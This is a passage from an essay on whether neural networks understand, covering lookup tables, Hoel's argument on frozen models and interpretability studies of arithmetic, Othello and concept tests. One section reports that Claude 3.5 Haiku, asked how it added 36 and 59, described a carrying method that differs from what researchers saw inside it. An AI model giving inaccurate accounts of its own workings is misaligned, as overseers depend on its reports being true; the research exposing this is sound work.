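In these results, a neural network is equivalent to nested conditionals only in the sense that the two have the same function. The results seem to support a new version of the everyday objection, that the network understands nothing because nested conditionals understand nothing. But this conclusion follows only if systems with the same function must also be alike in what they understand.

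Sceptics who accept that principle can't also appeal to Block's tree, which he designed to show that two systems can behave alike even though only one is intelligent. Someone who was sure that a network understood could also use the principle to conclude that the table understood too.

The principle does not take into account how a system gets its answers, which is the difference between Levesque's table of sums and his method for adding. In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, the blogger julianrdcosta gives a similar example of two chips that multiply single digits, one by looking up each product and the other by calculating it.

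A network also stores its branches differently from the equivalent tree. Jaakkola and Lee, in *Locally Constant Networks*, show that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M ends, because the branches share the same weights. Thirty units can therefore represent a tree with more than a billion ends. Adjusting one shared weight during training can change the answers on a huge number of branches at once, including branches that no training example reached. A tree that stores every branch separately would need a separate correction for each. This sharing partly explains how a network can handle new cases, though it doesn't guarantee that the network will handle them well.

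A tree and a network can give closely matching answers and still differ in how they produce them. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) uses a network to train a tree that imitates its answers but "works in a completely different way". Kumar (2026) studied networks with a single layer and limited weights in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*. With a suitable cut-off, the output of these networks can match a tree's yes-or-no decisions exactly, but the output itself can't match the tree's sudden jumps between 0 and 1. Very different outputs can also lead to the same decisions.

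*Consciousness* (2014) explains that, under integrated information theory, a network with feedback can have some consciousness, but a network without feedback that produces the same outputs has none. Whether or not the theory is right, someone can accept the conversions and still deny that the two systems have the same kind of mind.

### Does the argument prove too much?

The objection may also apply to people. Block's finiteness argument implies that someone could in principle list every series of experiences a person might have in a lifetime, with the person's response to each. The list would contain only conditionals, but nobody would conclude from it that people understand nothing.

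A sceptic's best answer is that a network consists of conditionals, whereas a list of them only describes how a person would respond. People don't work by looking things up in the list. A computer running a ReLU network does test the sum at every unit, and even a model with smooth functions runs on circuits whose outputs depend on simple conditions.

This answers the charge that the argument proves too much, but the sceptic is now relying on how the network works rather than on its equivalence to a tree or a table. Nerve cells also fire under some conditions and not others, so the sceptic still needs a further reason, such as Searle's appeal to the brain's causal powers or Seth's appeal to life. Converting the network into if-statements doesn't strengthen either appeal.

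Keller and Eisenmann find a similar mistake in the claim that language models can't understand because they only learn to predict the next token. A simple training goal doesn't imply simple processing. They compare training to evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but has led animals to defend territory and form social bonds. The comparison shows that a simple goal doesn't rule out understanding, but not that prediction leads to it.

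### What "fixed" means

Some recent sceptics instead point out that a released model no longer learns, because its weights are as fixed as its program. *SoftModel* (2026) notes that developers still use almost all neural models with fixed weights.

Developers have practical reasons for this. New training can make a model forget what it learned earlier. It also invalidates earlier checks, because test results, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one particular set of weights, as *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out. That paper is part of a growing body of research on models that could keep learning after release.

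Even when a model's weights are frozen, each new token changes the numbers passing through the network, and these affect what it writes next. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), which is sceptical of conscious AI, accepts that earlier states may influence later ones within a conversation. But it objects that when a chat product starts a new process and feeds it saved text, only a record carries over from the old one. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) distinguishes using information in the current text from learning that permanently changes the system.

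### Hoel's comparison with a lookup table

The neuroscientist Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, goes further and argues that frozen language models can't be conscious. His argument starts from how scientists test theories of consciousness. A theory predicts what a system experiences from how it works inside, and researchers compare that prediction with what they infer from its behaviour, such as a report of seeing red. Hoel thinks that a theory can fail in two ways:

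- Suppose researchers replace the system with another that behaves identically but works differently. If the theory's prediction changes while the behaviour stays the same, prediction and evidence no longer match, and the theory is false.
- If the theory looks only at behaviour, its prediction can never disagree with the evidence. Hoel calls such a theory trivial, because no experiment could count against it.

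Hoel then considers a lookup table. It has no interesting internal activity, and he thinks no theory could base a meaningful prediction on the fact that "some set of IF-THEN statements exist", so only a trivial theory could count the table as conscious. A very wide network with one layer can compute the same function as the table, and a language model can compute the same function as that network. If a theory counts the model as conscious because of its extra layers, for example, replacing the model with the wide network changes the prediction but not the behaviour. Hoel concludes that no testable and informative theory could count a frozen model as conscious.

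Hoel exempts people from his argument because they learn all the time. A fixed table always gives the same answer to the same input, so it can't replace someone whose answers change with experience. Hoel says that adding the person's whole history to the input wouldn't make the table a real replacement, because it would change what the system takes in. He thinks language models do something similar, since they are fed the whole conversation again for each new reply. His argument doesn't cover models during training, though he doesn't claim that they are conscious then.

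julianrdcosta replies that nobody could observe how the table behaves, because nobody could build it. Even for Pythia-12b, a fairly small model that takes up about 40 gigabytes, the table would need about 1.8 × 10^9641 bytes. In a comment below the post, Hoel apparently answered that a clearly defined machine could refute general relativity even if it were too large to build. This is much like Block's answer to the same complaint, and it is reasonable if the point is only whether a theory gives a consistent verdict. It does less to show that behaviour we actually observe is poor evidence of consciousness, since no real machine could produce it from a table.

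Another blogger, jacktlab, objects in *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?* that Hoel assumes two views are false: that consciousness is nothing beyond the processes that lead people to report experiences, and that a non-physical mind makes a measurable difference to matter. Hoel apparently replied that both views are extreme, and that language models still wouldn't be conscious if either were true. But that isn't obvious on the first view, because a machine might have those processes.

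Hoel's exemption for people also has a problem. When the judge asks Block's tree-searcher "What did I just ask you?", its answer depends on its place in the tree, which earlier messages have changed. So the machine is not static by Hoel's definition, although it is hardly more complicated than a table. A large enough tree could substitute for a person who learns, and Hoel would have to explain why moving down its branches doesn't count as learning. He admits that he hasn't ruled out every substitute for a learning system, and says that continual learning may be necessary for consciousness but not sufficient.

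Even if the argument works against conscious models, it doesn't carry over easily to understanding. If understanding means answering well in new cases, it is supposed to depend on behaviour, so Hoel's charge of triviality isn't an objection. On Dretske's theory, training can give a model's states their meaning, and they keep it after training stops. Some people with brain injuries can't form lasting memories, yet they can follow a story while someone tells it. Frozen weights may matter more if understanding includes staying open to correction. After a user explains a mistake, a model may answer correctly for the rest of the conversation, but unless something saves the explanation, the next conversation starts from the same weights and may well contain the same mistake.

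## What researchers find inside trained networks, 2022 to 2026

Two systems can give the same answers by different methods, so anyone who thinks the method matters has to look inside. The neuroscientist David Marr held that a full account of an information-processing system covers the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the hardware that carries it out. Keller and Eisenmann apply this to language models. Engineers understand the hardware well, and they set the problem when they chose the training goal. They mostly don't know the procedure, because it resulted from adjusting billions of weights during training. Researchers in a young field called mechanistic interpretability try to recover it.

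Researchers can read every number that a network calculates, which they can't do with a brain. One tool is a probe, a small separate model that they train to predict some fact from the network's inner activity, such as which discs are on a game board. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activity and see what happens to the answer. They may set a unit's output to zero, or replace it with the output the same unit gave for another input. For example, they can run the network on "226 − 68 =" but replace one unit's output with its output for "21 + 17 =". If this makes the answer 158 less likely, that unit was helping to produce 158.

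*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment on the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the model that was strongest when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, whether in English, another language or a picture. When asked about its physical form, the model normally replied that it had none, but when the researchers held the pattern at ten times its usual maximum, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

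### Addition on a clock face

Hours on a clock start again after 12, so 9 o'clock plus five hours is 2 o'clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses a small network that had learned this kind of addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On that clock 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions and tested it on the rest.

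The network began by memorising its training questions. It soon answered all of them correctly but did badly on the others, which were not used in training. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, it got nearly all the others right too.

By then it was treating each number as an angle. On the simplest version of its clock, the number a is a turn through a/113 of a full circle, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. Turning by a and then by b gives the angle for a + b, and a formula from school trigonometry calculates its cosine from the stored values:

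cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network then scores every possible answer c by turning back through the angle for c. The score is highest when that turn leads back to the starting point. A full turn changes nothing, so 126 and 13 have the same position, and the network needs no separate step to subtract 113.

One circle isn't precise enough, because the right answer, 13, scores 1 and 14 scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the basic angle, and adds up the scores. If the five scores are weighted equally, 13 gets a total of 5 and 14 gets about −2.

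Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent improved it slightly. They also found that the trigonometric method had formed gradually, alongside the memorised answers, before the test results jumped. The jump came in the last stage of training, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

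This early result came from a tiny network, but researchers have since found the method in other networks. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), networks that seemed to add in two different ways, called the clock and the pizza, share one abstract algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in a network that does these sums with images.

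The units in Nanda's network are ReLUs, which are conditionals, so the result shows that a network of conditionals can learn a general method nobody gave it and discard the answers it had memorised. But nothing in the network is about hours. It could equally well count seats around a table with 113 places, just as the hamburger program would work for parcels.

### The Othello board

In the game Othello, each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

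Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves, mostly from computer-generated games. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet more than 99 per cent of the moves it predicted were legal. In one test the researchers trained it without any games that began with a certain opening move, which excluded about a quarter of all possible games. The network still predicted legal moves in those games, so it wasn't just repeating games from its training.

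Li's team then trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Simple probes, which only calculate weighted sums, were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. More complicated ones reduced the errors to as little as 1.7 per cent, but they might have been calculating part of the answer themselves. Later in 2023 Nanda and others found that simple probes were right over 99 per cent of the time when trained to label pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This makes sense, because the same rules then cover both players.

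Both teams also changed discs on the board inside the network, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is strong evidence that the network uses the board to choose its moves. Yuan and Søgaard repeated the work with several other language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), and Beckmann and Queloz report that these models formed strikingly similar boards.

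The network has to keep this board up to date somehow. In 2024 a team that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager argued that it does so with many local rules. One unit follows a rule like this:

```
if the last move was A4
and B4 is occupied
and C4 is occupied:
    mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs"
```

The rule can be wrong, because the opponent may have played A4 to trap discs in another direction, and D4 may be empty. Presumably other units usually correct the error.

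Karvonen and Rager also worked on the follow-up, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025). It fitted a decision tree to each unit's activity. The trees had at most four tests in a row, compared with three in the hamburger program. In one layer, they accounted for over 70 per cent of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 units. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such units with the matching trees, but did much worse when they removed the units altogether.

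Part of this network therefore behaves like a collection of small decision trees. This fits the earlier finding, because the network uses these local rules to maintain its record of the board and find legal moves. Winograd wrote SHRDLU's rules and its record of the table himself, whereas this network developed both by training on lists of moves. Othello, however, is a closed world of 64 squares with nothing hidden. The network also seemed to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because cruder rules were good enough by then.

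### Sums by rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four general-purpose language models, the newest from 2024, do arithmetic without writing out any working. They found what they call a "bag of heuristics", a large set of rules of thumb that each push the answer in roughly the right direction, rather than the general method or memorised answers they had expected.

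In Llama3-8B, the model the researchers examined most closely, about 200 units in each of the later layers, or roughly 1.5 per cent of the layer, were enough to get most sums right. The researchers could match 91 per cent of these units to a few types of condition. Some units respond when the result or one of the numbers in the sum lies in a certain range. Others respond to particular digits or to a remainder, such as 2 after division by 5. A few respond when the two numbers are equal, which raises the score of the answer 0 in a subtraction.

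The sum 226 − 68 shows how such rules can combine:

```
if the result lies between 150 and 180:
    add 1 to the score of every number from 150 to 180
if the first number ends in 6 and the second in 8:
    add 1 to the score of every number ending in 8
if the result leaves 2 when divided by 3:
    add 1 to the score of every number that does the same
print the number with the highest score
```

The first rule describes a real unit in the model. The other two are simplified examples of the types the researchers found, and the model combines far more rules, with unequal weights. A rough idea of the two numbers is enough to apply the first rule without knowing the answer in advance, because any number in the 220s minus any number in the 60s lies between 151 and 169. The third rule requires only the remainders of 226 and 68.

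| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | no | yes | no | 1 |
| 155 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 188 | no | yes | yes | 2 |

Only 158 satisfies all three rules, though no single rule gives the answer by itself. These are conditional rules, and some are about the program's subject matter, as MYCIN's were. But programmers wrote only the code that adjusts the weights. Training produced the rules, and researchers put them into words afterward.

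To test whether the rules cause the answers, the team switched off all the units of one type at a time. Accuracy on sums that met that type's condition fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other sums. It didn't fall to zero, partly because each sum relies on several rules. Accuracy fell much further when the team switched off units for many of the conditions that one sum met. The evidence is good, but the researchers chose the types by eye and acknowledge that they may have imposed human categories on the model.

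The model's bag of heuristics is somewhere between Levesque's giant table and his pamphlet. The model does something like what he counted as adding, since it works out the size and the last digit of the result separately and then combines them. But its method doesn't extend easily to longer numbers, because a rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result of 15,000.

A model can also work through a problem in steps before it answers. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, trained a small model to write out every step of school multiplication. For 5847 × 2 it starts with 7 × 2 = 14, writes down 4 and carries 1, then works out 4 × 2 + 1 = 9, and so on to 11,694. They report that this training made the model much better at generalising. So the same kind of network can use rules of thumb when it answers in a single pass and a proper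 method when it writes out its working.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two main paths running in parallel. One estimates the answer at around 92. The other uses the 6 and the 9 to compute the last digit, 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

Anthropic also asked the model how it had done the sum. The model described the method people learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. That isn't what the researchers had seen inside it, probably because the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations but learned to do them in whatever way made its predictions more accurate.

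This makes a model's description of its own method poor evidence of what the method is. It doesn't show that the model can't add, since people often can't say how they do things either.

### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use these experiments to replace the question of whether language models understand with a question about which mechanisms they contain. They start from an idea common among philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They then distinguish three levels, according to what a mechanism connects:

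| Level | What the mechanism connects | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | different appearances of one thing | the Golden Gate Bridge pattern |
| State of the world | things and the facts about them, including facts that change | the Othello board |
| Principled | many facts, through one rule that covers them all | addition on the 113-hour clock |

Arithmetic in ordinary language models is hard to classify in this table. Claude, for example, combines a general rule for the last digit with a rough estimate. Beckmann and Queloz say that a language model contains a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised passages to real principles, and that these mostly work in parallel with little central control. They compare its output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise.

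Researchers have found a circuit that processes the logical form of arguments, but other circuits that respond to the content can outweigh it. When they do, the model is less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd.

The top level is also more limited than it sounds. The clock network uses one rule for all its sums, but it can't apply that rule to a 12-hour clock or to anything else. Beckmann and Queloz recognise this limit and call such understanding crystallised, meaning that it formed during training and then stopped developing. They distinguish it from fluid understanding, the ability to find a new principle while working on a new problem.

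In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) reaches a similar view. On his account, a system understands some property of a thing if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable link to that thing and supports reliable predictions. He thinks neural networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured", made of pieces that work locally but are poorly unified. He leaves language models for later because people tend to conflate whether a model understands language with whether understanding language gives it any understanding of the world.

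### Correct definitions, wrong applications

If a model's abilities come in separate pieces, it may define a concept correctly and yet fail to use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't.

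The models defined concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed about 40 per cent of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example of it. When asked only whether something was an example, they were wrong about 27 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The researchers also asked each model to judge examples it had just produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, but o3-mini, which was trained to reason before answering, did so in fewer than 2 per cent.

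The researchers assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it, but many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet and couldn't write one in regular iambic pentameter. To show that the tasks weren't simply too hard, the researchers rely on mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, and the failed rhyme is a convincing example. The study gives good reason to doubt that an exam designed for people measures the same thing in a model. But it tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its error rates may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

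Failures can also be hard to interpret. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the person would expect chocolate. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and the model failed to recognise that the person could now see the popcorn. He concluded that it probably had no grasp of other people's beliefs. But in 2025 another team found that many errors of this kind disappeared when the text spelled out what being transparent implied, so the models may have misunderstood the bag rather than the person's beliefs.

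Keyon Vafa, who also worked on the Manhattan and Potemkin studies, led a related experiment on planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), he and his colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions well. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a system that has learned Newton's law of gravity. The forces it predicted didn't obey that law. The formula that best fit them made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

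As with the Manhattan routes, the network made accurate predictions without learning the right model. But this doesn't show that it understood nothing about orbits. Kepler described the planets' paths decades before Newton explained them, and nobody says that Kepler understood nothing. The result also applies to a network trained only on orbits, not to a language model that has learned Newton's law from textbooks. The clock network did find a compact rule, and together the two results suggest that researchers have to examine each case separately.

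### What a follower of Searle can accept

Someone who agrees with Searle can accept all these findings. The operator in the room could do the Othello network's arithmetic by hand and keep its board up to date without knowing the board existed. Altering the board would change the next move, but Searle had already granted that a running program produces its next stage.

Ben Slama and Armetta teach a model to multiply. They begin with the Chinese Room argument and say their method doesn't claim to solve the problem it raises, which is that a model's symbols have no grounding in experience.

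A sceptic who relies on Block's tree has to concede more. The clock network and the Othello network clearly show that training on prediction can produce something better than matching surface patterns. Beckmann and Queloz describe a common view that language models only match such patterns in text, which would make them close to Block's machine. The sceptic can still say that a particular answer came from memory or a crude shortcut, but now has to show it for that answer.

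The experiments also make it harder to say that any meaning in a network exists only in an observer's interpretation. People chose the labels "mine" and "yours", but changing one of these states led to moves that fit the changed board, and that result doesn't depend on the labels. On conceptual-role theories, such evidence counts towards a state being about something. On causal theories, there is still the question of what connects the state to actual discs, and this network learned from computer-generated games that had none. None of the experiments tests whether a network feels anything.

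### Do people also rely on heaps of heuristics?

People also reason with untidy heuristics, which is one reply to some sceptics who accept that these mechanisms exist but think a bag of heuristics is too untidy to count as understanding. To add 36 and 59, one person may notice that 59 is nearly 60, add 60 and take away 1, while another may know from the 6 and the 9 that the answer ends in 5. People are also more willing to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion, much as content overrides logic in the models.

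On WBUR's *Brainwaves* in February 2026, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell said that early AI programs modelled thought as a series of logical steps, and that "it turns out that's not how we think". She added that nobody understands human thought very well, though she believes it is very different from what language models do.

Beckmann and Queloz agree that people use many shortcuts, but they think people differ from networks in being able to override them and to look for a few principles that explain many facts. Someone who gets 85 for 36 + 59 by a shortcut can go back, add the columns and find the mistake, and may also be able to explain why the two methods have to give the same answer.

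This objection is better than the one about untidiness, but it doesn't separate all people from all models. Many people who add well can't explain why carrying works. A model that writes out its working can check a sum by a second method, even if it reached its first answer by rules of thumb.
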